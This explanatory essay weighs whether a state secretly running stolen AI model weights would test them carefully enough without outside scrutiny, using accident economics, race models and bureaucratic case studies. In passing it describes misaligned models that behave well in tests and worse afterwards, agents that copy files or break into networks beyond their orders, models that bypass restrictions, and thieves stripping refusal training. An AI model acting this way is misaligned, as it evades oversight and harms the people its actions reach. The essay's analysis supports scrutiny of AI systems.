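# Whether a secret AI operator's own stake in avoiding accidents replaces external scrutiny

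## The claim, and what outsiders add to testing

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

A secret operator is a state body that runs an AI model while hiding that it has it. For example, a state without a leading model of its own could steal the weights of a foreign one and use it in its intelligence service, armed forces or research institutes, and it would probably keep quiet about it. Only a secret operator's own staff and superiors can scrutinize what it does, whereas an AI company also faces complaints from users, questions from journalists, tests by outside evaluators and lawsuits from injured people.

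People who think about AI risk disagree on how much it matters if a state runs AI in secret without external scrutiny, meaning examination by people the operator does not command and cannot silence. Some hold that it matters little, because the state would suffer from an accident and will therefore test with care. They claim that the operator's own stake, the share of an accident's harm that it would bear itself, can replace external scrutiny. An accident here is harm that nobody in charge intended, such as an AI agent breaking into a network it had no orders to touch. Some accidents would come from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses methods its operator did not intend.

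### What a thief gets and what stays behind

Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on protecting weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Besides the weights, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure set before training. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

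Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, described the consequences of stealing a model in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A company can monitor what its customers ask of a model because their requests pass through its servers, but a thief runs the model on its own machines, beyond that monitoring. Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a thief can remove the refusals with some further training. The maker's test results may not hold for the thief's altered version, because the maker tested the model before that change.

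Much of what the maker knows about the model is not in the weights. The maker has records of which data went into training, which behaviour was rewarded, what went wrong and how engineers patched it. It also has lists of known faults, software that monitors the model at work, and staff who have spent months with it and its predecessors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) relies on such knowledge to assess whether the company's models might sabotage work. It draws on experience with earlier models and on the incentives that training had created, as well as on tests of the finished model. Someone who held only the weights could rerun the tests but could not reconstruct the rest of the argument.

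The size of this handicap depends on what the thief took. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay on attackers' motives, argues that the weights reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer built the model. But he adds that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets too. Developers also publish a good deal about their models' faults and their testing methods. A thorough thief might therefore lack mainly the developer's staff and the knowledge they never wrote down.

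Banerjee also explains why a state would hide its theft of a leading American model. Exposure would damage its diplomatic relations, and the developer could recognise its model in public use, for example if it had planted a passphrase that triggers a particular response. He considers models that a company uses internally but has not yet released the most valuable, if they speed up AI research. A state that stole one of these might run a model that its developer had not finished testing.

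### How well the labs protect their weights

RAND's study sets out five levels of security. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies, called this "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable nation-state actor".

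Anthropic disputes the assessment. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the company objected that RAND had carried out the reviews without access to its internal systems. The objection may well be fair as to the exact rating. It does not touch the main point, since Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 put state attackers who use novel techniques "out of scope" for its safeguards and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. (Frontier developers are the companies with the most capable models.)

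Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen's remedies are to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and let fewer employees near sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of models. Attackers without a state's resources can also get in. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company's systems falls short of stealing its weights, but a state service can commit far more people and money.

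As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, but neither was a known state operation. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

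Distillation differs from stealing weights, although news reports often confuse the two. A company that distils a model sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The original weights never leave their maker. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Because a company that distils trains the resulting model itself, it has the training records and staff who know the model. It also often sells or publishes the model, which lets outsiders test it. A state that runs stolen weights in secret did not train the model and does not release it for outsiders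 to test.

### The argument from self-interest

In its strongest form the argument for relying on the operator's own stake has four premises.

1. An accident would hurt the operator.
2. The operator knows this.
3. The operator can find the faults that would cause an accident.
4. The operator's decisions follow its interest.

If all four hold, the operator will look for dangerous faults, find them, and either fix them or leave the model switched off, so outsiders would add little.

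There are good arguments for this claim. A misaligned model inside an intelligence service could damage the service's own networks or leak its secrets. Secrecy may even increase the operator's stake, because an accident that foreigners noticed could expose the theft. And a state rich enough to steal and run a frontier model can presumably afford capable testers, who can read the published literature on evaluation (structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do).

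Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has argued that armed forces have an incentive to avoid unreliable weapons because such weapons fail the side that fields them. Some writers on China similarly argue that a leadership so concerned with political control would not field an AI it could not control. Both arguments are plausible when the operator can tell whether its system is reliable. Testers can see when a missile misses its target, but an AI model can behave well throughout its tests and badly afterwards, so an operator's wish for a reliable system does not ensure that it gets one.

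Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He was writing about American companies that might build artificial general intelligence, AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and hide it for some months. Most of his reasoning also applies to thieves, though he wasn't writing about them. He predicts that in a secret project, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of leaders would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Those leaders would be reluctant to consult outside experts, because any of them might leak. They would also be motivated to believe that they hadn't been taking huge risks and that the methods they had approved were sound. He thinks the most likely result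 is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

Kokotajlo offers a forecast that he says he is not confident in, and supports it with an analogy to the Manhattan Project. The forecast is useful here because it grants so much of the self-interest argument. The leaders he describes would suffer badly from a failure and have every reason to prevent one, but they fail anyway because too few people are looking for problems and those few want to find that the system is safe.

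His is one line of attack. The wider debate has produced four counterpoints, and they strike at different premises.

Harm to foreigners counts against premise 1, that an accident would hurt the operator. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Suppose a stolen model, set to probe foreign networks, shuts down a hospital abroad. The operator may face no consequences as long as nobody traces the attack, since victims cannot sue or retaliate against an operator they cannot identify. If they do trace it, the operator faces consequences for the theft as well as the accident. So secrecy can shrink or enlarge the operator's stake, depending on how likely an accident is to expose the operator.

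Faults that insiders cannot see count against premise 3, that the operator can find them. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, but it still says that reliably detecting the most worrying behaviour before release is challenging. A thief would start with less than Anthropic, which had the training records, tools and staff.

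Deadlines can undermine the argument even if the operator has a stake in avoiding accidents. Officials may rush a model into service to meet a date when the state would be better off waiting, which contradicts premise 4, that decisions follow the operator's interest. Or the state may benefit from speed, say because it fears that a rival will get ahead, and cut testing short for that reason. In that case the premise holds, but the conclusion still fails because avoiding accidents is only one of the operator's interests. Defenders of the argument need to add that accidents would harm the operator more than delay would, and they seldom argue for this.

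Blame avoidance, officials' habit of acting to escape blame rather than to prevent harm, counts against premise 4 too. A state's decisions are made by many people, each with their own interests. An official who reports a dangerous fault may lose a promotion, while one who stays silent may have moved to another post before anything goes wrong. Blame avoidance also weakens premise 2 if reports of faults don't reach the leadership, which then doesn't know what it is risking.

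A secret operator with some stake in avoiding accidents will do some testing, and none of this shows that it would be careless. People disagree about how far its testing would fall short of the testing outsiders would have prompted.

### What outsiders do, and who they are today

Outsiders can find faults that insiders missed, partly because there are more of them. Kokotajlo guesses that openness would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the study of a model's safety. Outsiders also work differently. OpenAI describes its arrangement with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the outside team applies its own methods and reaches its own assessment. For GPT-5, this testing covered areas including deception and the subversion of oversight. In July 2026 the evaluation firm Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage, and its *Scheming research*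 lists pre-release versions among those it compared.

Outsiders sometimes find problems that nobody assigned them to look for. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access path had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took any weights. The company was plainly willing and able to act, but it had lacked the information. A secret operator cannot expect such a tip, because outsiders do not know it exists.

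Outsiders can also make a company bear some of the harm from its accidents that would otherwise fall only on other people. Courts can make the company pay for that harm, customers can leave, and bad publicity can speed up both. None of this can happen to an operator nobody can identify.

Finally, outsiders make warnings hard to ignore, because a manager can shelve an internal memo more easily than a published one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, set out the differences between them, and promised to publish again if changes in Anthropic's public text materially affected its opinions. Readers can therefore compare what the company wrote with an independent reviewer's opinion of it. Such publicity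 does not change who makes the decision. Even under the openness that Kokotajlo proposes, he expects the same small group to decide, though after hearing from more people.

An organisation can get part of this from within. For a risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave all the text it withheld from the public to METR, an outside organisation, and to its own Stress-Testing Team, and asked each whether the omissions were appropriate. A state can similarly have an internal reviewer, a unit inside the state that checks the operator but does not answer to it, such as an inspector general with the right clearances. Secrecy does not rule this out, so even a secret operator can be checked by someone other than itself.

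Outside access to the leading companies grew considerably in 2026. In February and March, METR ran a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

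On 15 October Anthropic went further, announcing in "An update on independent evaluators" that six METR staff now had access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

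These agreements fall just short of external scrutiny, because the companies chose to let the evaluators in and kept some say over what the public reads. Still, a company that removed its evaluators would have to do so publicly, and people would ask why.

Governments also test models. CyberScoop reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have had access to models, safety filters and training data at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to let the American centre evaluate their new models before release, according to the Financial Times' *Google, xAI and Microsoft agree to US national security reviews*. These institutes are outsiders to the companies whose models they test, but if a state ran a stolen model, its own institute would at best be an internal reviewer, and the operator would first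 have to tell it that the model exists.

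## Economic models of how much care an operator takes

Economists have a standard model of how much people spend on preventing accidents when part of the harm would fall on others. The model assumes that people act in their own interest, which favors the argument that a secret operator will test carefully. Under that assumption, the model gives how much testing the operator would choose.

### The accident model

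Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, used the model to compare lawsuits with safety rules in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A party spends x on care, and an accident doing harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·h. A party that had to pay for all the harm would choose that level on its own. Many parties expect to pay less, because victims may never sue or the damage may exceed what the party owns. Shavell accounts for this by multiplying the harm by the chance of a lawsuit and capping the payment at the party's assets. In either case, the party takes too little care.

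For a secret operator, care mostly means testing, and testing takes time. Let x be the months of testing before the operator puts an AI model to work, and c the cost of each month, including what the state loses by waiting. H is the total harm an accident would do, and s is the share of it that the operator would bear. The operator minimises

c·x + s·H·p(x).

Suppose that each month of testing removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that

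p(x) = p₀·e^(−kx),

where p₀ is the risk without any testing and k measures how fast the testers find and fix faults. The operator should stop when a little more testing would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens when c = s·H·k·p(x). Solving for x gives

x* = (1/k)·ln(s·H·p₀·k/c).

If the result is negative, even the first day of testing costs the operator more than it saves, and x* is zero.

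Under the same stopping condition, the operator accepts a risk of c/(s·H·k). This does not depend on the starting risk p₀, so an operator with a more dangerous AI model tests for longer but stops at the same level of risk. If the operator's share of the harm falls by a factor of ten, the risk it accepts rises tenfold, or to p₀ if that is lower, in which case it does no testing.

### A worked example

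These numbers are illustrative. Without testing, the chance of an accident is 20%. With k at 0.5 per month, the risk halves about every 1.4 months of testing. An accident does $10 billion of harm, and a month of testing and delay costs $50 million, or $250 million under a deadline.

| Case | Months of testing | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator bears all the harm | 6.0 | 1% |
| Operator bears a tenth of the harm | 1.4 | 10% |
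| Bears all the harm, under a deadline | 2.8 | 5% |
| Bears a tenth of the harm, under a deadline | 0 | 20% |
| Bears all the harm, but believes p₀ is 2% | 1.4 | 10% |
| Bears all the harm, but its tests cannot reveal 30% of the risk | 5.3 | 7% |

An operator that bears a tenth of the harm has reason to test for 1.4 months instead of 6.0. The longer testing would cost it about $230 million more and reduce its own expected loss by only $90 million. Everyone else's expected loss would fall by $810 million, but the operator doesn't count this externality. If it bore less than 5% of the harm, it would not test at all.

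With a deadline, an operator that bears all the harm accepts a 5% risk. That is the right decision for the state if delay costs the state itself $250 million a month. If the missed date would hurt only the officials in charge, a 1% risk would serve the state better. An operator still does some testing when it either faces a deadline or bears only a small share of the harm, but it does none when both are true.

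An operator that mistakes a 20% risk for a 2% risk may be the hardest to correct from within. After 1.4 months it calculates that it has cut the risk to 1%, the level a well-informed operator reaches after six months. The true risk is still 10%, and the operator could not discover this from its own calculation.

Testing cannot reduce the risk from faults that the tests cannot reveal. In the example, these faults account for 6 of the 20 percentage points, so testing can reduce only the other 14. The operator reduces those 14 to 1 and stops, which leaves a total of 7%. Even years of further testing would not bring the total below 6%.

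The formula covers how carefully the operator tests, not whether it should run the AI model at all. Shavell treats that choice separately, as the level of activity, in his encyclopaedia article *Liability for accidents* (2008). If an operator bears a tenth of the harm, its testing and expected loss together cost it about $169 million. It would therefore run the model for any benefit above that, although the expected cost to the world is about $1.07 billion.

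In the model, lawsuits would raise s, and outside testing could raise k, correct a false belief about p₀ and lower the floor. An internal reviewer can do some of this too, for example by telling the leadership that the risk is 20% rather than 2%. But if the state bears only a tenth of the harm, a reviewer whose job is to protect the state's interest has no reason to ask for more than 1.4 months.

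Shavell's remedy for weak incentives is a required standard of care, which applies no matter how little a party would have to pay after an accident. In his numerical example, the parties could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Liability worked better than a uniform standard when they had $80,000 in assets and faced a 90% chance of a lawsuit, but the standard worked better when they had $60,000 and faced a 50% chance. Foreign regulators cannot enforce a standard on an operator they do not know about, so a secret operator's own state would have to impose one.

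### Retaliation, exposure and catastrophe

Defenders of the self-interest argument can reply that a tenth is far too low a share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of AI risks, notes that a thief escapes the legal and commercial pressures on AI companies. But other pressures could take their place.

Retaliation might make the operator bear more of the harm. Suppose that 5% of the harm falls on the operator's own country, that the foreign victims have a 10% chance of tracing the rest, and that they would then do half as much damage in return. The operator would expect to bear just under 10% of the harm. Shavell's rule for making up the difference is that if victims catch the injurer with probability q, the penalty has to equal the harm divided by q. With a 10% chance of tracing the operator, the victims would have to answer a $10 billion accident with $100 billion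 of damage. Few governments would do that over an accident, and the operator knows this. If they could trace half of all accidents, retaliation worth twice the harm would be enough, which is more plausible.

Exposure of the theft could matter more to the operator than its share of the direct harm. Suppose exposure would cost it $8 billion through sanctions, lost access to foreign chips and tighter security at the companies it might steal from next. If half of all accidents led to exposure, an operator that bore a tenth of the direct harm would have $5 billion at stake instead of $1 billion. It would test for 4.6 months and accept a 2% risk of an accident instead of 10%.

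An operator that fears exposure can spend money on concealment instead of care, for instance by running its operations through other people's servers so that a failure looks like ordinary crime. This makes exposure less likely but doesn't prevent accidents. Fear of leaks also keeps the testing team small. If the small team finds faults half as fast, the same operator tests for 6.4 months and still ends up with a 4% risk. Even after exposure, the operator may keep the stolen AI model, since the copy stays on its machines.

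The argument from self-interest is strongest for catastrophes. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of harm, of which the operator's country would suffer 5%, or $500 billion. With the other values unchanged, the operator tests for 13.8 months and accepts a risk of 0.02%. An operator that bore all the harm would accept only 0.001%, but both test extensively. A state may therefore have ample reason to guard against an AI that could ruin it, but little to guard against one that might shut down a foreign hospital.

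An operator's stake in avoiding accidents motivates care only against dangers that the operator believes in and can test for. Leaders who consider a catastrophe impossible set p₀ at zero and do not test for it. The stake also stops growing with the size of the harm once a state could lose everything it has, just as assets cap liability in Shavell's model.

### Racing against a rival

The worked example used a fixed cost of delay, but in a race that cost depends on what the rival would do with the extra month. Standard economic advice is to put off an irreversible investment when mistakes are costly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a rival's domination weakens the case for waiting. Officials might even tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of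 an AI Race* (2026). In the worked example, an operator that bore all the harm would accept a 10% risk if it thought each month of delay cost $500 million.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

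When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, for an expected value of just under 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 times 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower has nothing to gain from cutting corners. At an enmity of 1, the follower is more tempted to do so, and the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, which raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%.

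In this model, knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study rival states that may deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. They find that a lagging state cuts corners when the rivals are highly adversarial and it is fairly close behind. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. When the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, it does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up.

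An invented example shows why a state close behind the leader can be the most reckless. Suppose a state assigns a value of −1 to a disaster, −0.6 to losing the race and 0 to winning. Rushing always brings a 20% chance of disaster, but how much it improves the state's chance of winning depends on the state's position in the race.

| Position | Chance of winning if it waits | Chance of winning if it rushes | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it rushes |
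|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Close behind | 10% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Level | 50% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Only the state that is close behind does better by rushing. The state far behind would probably lose even if it rushed, and the state that is level with its rival already has a good chance of winning without rushing. The result depends on enmity, which determines how bad losing is. If the harm from losing is 0.9 instead of 0.6, states in all three positions do better by rushing, and if it is 0.3, none of them do.

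Safer technology can also lead to more risk-taking, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Suppose an operator can run a stolen AI model under tight limits, with a 2% chance of an accident, or without limits, with a 20% chance. Removing the limits is worth an extra $500 million, and an accident would cost the operator $5 billion. The added risk costs $900 million on average, so the operator keeps the limits. Then somebody publishes a technique that cuts the 20% risk to 10%. The added risk would then cost only $400 million on average, so the operator removes the limits, and the chance of an accident rises from 2% to 10%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this effect risk compensation, and finds that it weakens or reverses the benefit of safety improvements when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. If the operator had already been running the model without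 limits, the same technique would have halved the risk.

### When self-interest favours restraint

Competition does not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady pace. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model leaves out harm to anyone else, so only the firms' own stake can give them a reason to slow down.

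If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the risk is high enough, restraint is still stable but racing flat out is not. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Once the firms in the model can hide their progress for a time, restraint at intermediate risk survives only if the delay before a rival finds out is short. With a longer delay, a firm that speeds up in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At high risk, restraint can survive a delay of any length. Secrecy therefore does the most damage at intermediate risk. However, risk in this model depends on how far the most capable deployed AI is ahead of safety. A thief that carelessly ran a copy of an existing AI would add no risk,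 so the model leaves out much of what makes a secret operator worrying.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states and superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant tasks. If losing control would do enough harm compared with the benefit of winning, each state does better by pausing even if the other races. If the harm would be somewhat smaller, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In a case they call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the chance to race. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the harm they perceive rather than the real harm, so a state that underestimates the danger will race when pausing is in its interest.

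An experiment gives some reason to doubt that people take more care when they have more to lose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

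Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also seemed to choose it more often, though that result was weaker and came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. The players were individuals in a short game, whereas a state has advisers and months to think. Still, many players took the risk even though they alone would bear the whole setback.

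### Where a thief that has just caught up stands

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that theft can wipe out much of a leader's advantage. Race models differ on whether a smaller lead makes the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety falls to zero when the two sides are level, because either would fall behind by taking a precaution that the other skips. Roussel and colleagues also find that the pressure to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard that was ready to gamble becomes less dangerous when it catches up.

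Secrecy changes the first of these results. The victim of an undetected theft still believes it has a lead and keeps its old level of safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the thief then need only be slightly less careful than its victim to win. Safety would fall to zero later, if the victim discovered the theft and cut its precautions in response.

The more hopeful result applies only partly to a thief. A state that catches up through its own research learns how the technology fails, whereas a thief can match the leader's capability overnight while knowing much less about the AI model's faults. In the accident model, the thief has the leader's p₀ and H, a lower k, and possibly a false belief about p₀.

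The tie also doesn't last, because the victim goes on to build its next AI model. Unless the thief can steal that model too, or use the first to speed up its own research, it is soon close behind its rival again. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a highly adversarial state is most willing to take risks when it is in that position. The theft may therefore lead to a period of relative caution followed by a more dangerous one.

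### Values that nobody has measured

None of these models gives the real values of s, c or p. The operator's share depends on where an accident would do damage and whether anyone could trace it. The cost of delay depends on what a state's leaders expect to gain from a few months' advantage, which they do not publish. Even the companies that make the AI models are uncertain how probable an accident is. The shape of p(x) is also a guess. Testers may find the easy faults first, in which case each further month removes a smaller fraction of the risk than the formula assumes.

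Researchers fill such gaps with estimates. Roussel and colleagues set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts (impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize) and calculates the size of each for a period of rapid AI progress. This helps show which part matters most under given assumptions, but it concerns how fast competing developers move, not how thoroughly a hidden operator tests a stolen copy.

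With the other values in the worked example held fixed, an operator that bears all the harm accepts a 1% risk, and one that bears 5% of the harm accepts a 20% risk. A defender and a critic of the self-interest argument could therefore agree on the algebra but differ twentyfold in their estimates of the danger because they disagree about the operator's share of the harm.

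## Bad news, blame and deadlines inside bureaucracies

In the economic models, the operator is a single decision-maker who knows everything its testers know. In a real state, one official tests the AI model, another sets the schedule and a third decides whether to stop the work. Each of them may be better off keeping quiet about a fault, even if the resulting accident would do the state great harm.

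### How a warning gets lost

Suppose a tester in a secret programme notices that a stolen AI model sometimes copies files to computers it was not told to access. Only a minister can halt the programme. The tester reports to a manager, who reports to a director, who reports to the minister.

The tester has to decide whether to report the problem. The model misbehaved in two runs out of a hundred, so the report may look like a false alarm, and it will delay the team's work. Staff at AI companies have similar worries. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to publish whistleblowing policies, quotes one insider as saying that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A tester in a secret programme may have more to fear, because it is hard to change jobs without telling a new employer about the old one.

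When a manager has promised a working system by a certain date, everyone will notice a delay but not an accident that was avoided. The manager can respond to a warning by asking for more evidence until the deadline has passed, or describe "unauthorised copying" as "minor irregularities" in a summary. Officials in China have gone further and falsified figures. Warnings may also go unheeded, as some alerts at OpenAI did in 2026.

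The director may prefer not to be warned of a danger, because a director who hasn't received a warning can truthfully deny having known. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a review showing that a company knew of a danger and did not respond may help establish negligence in court. A secret operator need not fear a lawsuit, but an internal inquiry could use a written warning against the director in the same way.

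Secrecy rules make it hard to bypass any of these people. Staff in secret programmes usually learn only what their jobs require, so the tester may not know who else works on the model. Asking an outside expert whether the copying is serious may be a crime.

If the tester, the manager and the director each have a 70% chance of passing on the warning, it reaches the minister only 34% of the time. If the tester could go straight to an internal reviewer who always briefed the minister, the warning would arrive 70% of the time, failing only when the tester stayed silent. In the accident model, a fault that testers find but nobody reports has the same effect as one that the tests cannot reveal.

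The minister also has to understand the warning. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts for *AI and the Future of National Security*. In written answers, respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that policymakers have no independent capacity to evaluate AI. They were describing a government that can consult outside experts openly, which a secret operator cannot do.

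### Why officials avoid blame

Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else or find a scapegoat.

A secret programme has no voters watching it, but its officials still have careers to protect. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) apply this idea to officeholders in general, and distinguish how officeholders act when they anticipate blame from how they act once they are blamed. They borrow the distinction between "blame makers" and "blame takers" from Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2011). For an AI company, the blame makers include journalists, customers and courts. For an official in a secret programme, they are mostly superiors and perhaps rival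 agencies, so the official has little reason to worry about a fault they will never notice.

Hood describes several ways officials can avoid blame. They can argue that the harm was small or somebody else's fault, arrange in advance for another body to be formally responsible, or follow set procedures so closely that nobody can criticise their judgement. This last method may produce a lot of testing. A director who orders two hundred standard tests and files the results has a good defence at any later inquiry, whether or not those tests could have found the fault that caused the accident.

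### How a known fault becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can also discuss a fault openly for years and still not act on it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, which let hot gas escape.

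The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to departures from what they once considered safe because each departure is small and nothing terrible has happened yet.

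On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers objected that the evidence was thin. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the advice. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not hear about the dispute.

Vaughan found that managers had largely followed NASA's own rules, and that years of pressure to fly had shaped what everyone regarded as normal. She rejected the common explanation that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. She also described "structural secrecy", in which divisions between offices and contractors keep people from seeing the whole problem even when nobody is hiding anything. A secret programme would add deliberate barriers to these divisions.

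NASA had a large stake in avoiding the accident, which grounded its shuttles for more than two and a half years. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the official investigation concluded that NASA's culture and structure had contributed as much to the loss as the foam that damaged the heat shield. Defenders of the self-interest argument can fairly reply that journalists and Congress were watching NASA and that this attention prevented neither accident. But most outsiders had not seen the engineers' doubts about the seals. Public inquiries later revealed those doubts, and NASA had to redesign the joint before it could fly again.

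The same drift could happen with an AI model. Suppose it bypasses a restriction during a test, does no harm, and the team records this as a known quirk. A month later the model bypasses two restrictions, and the team compares this with the quirk instead of the original rule that it should bypass none. People outside the team would be more likely to find both events alarming.

### Can armed forces run dangerous technology safely?

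Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however well people manage them. Complex interactions mean that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

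An AI agent that acts within seconds across several computer networks seems to be both complex and tightly coupled. An operator can loosen the coupling by making the agent wait for human approval, but this sacrifices some of the speed that made the agent attractive. Perrow's theory implies that outside testers would not foresee every combination of failures either, though outsiders could still question whether to run the system at all.

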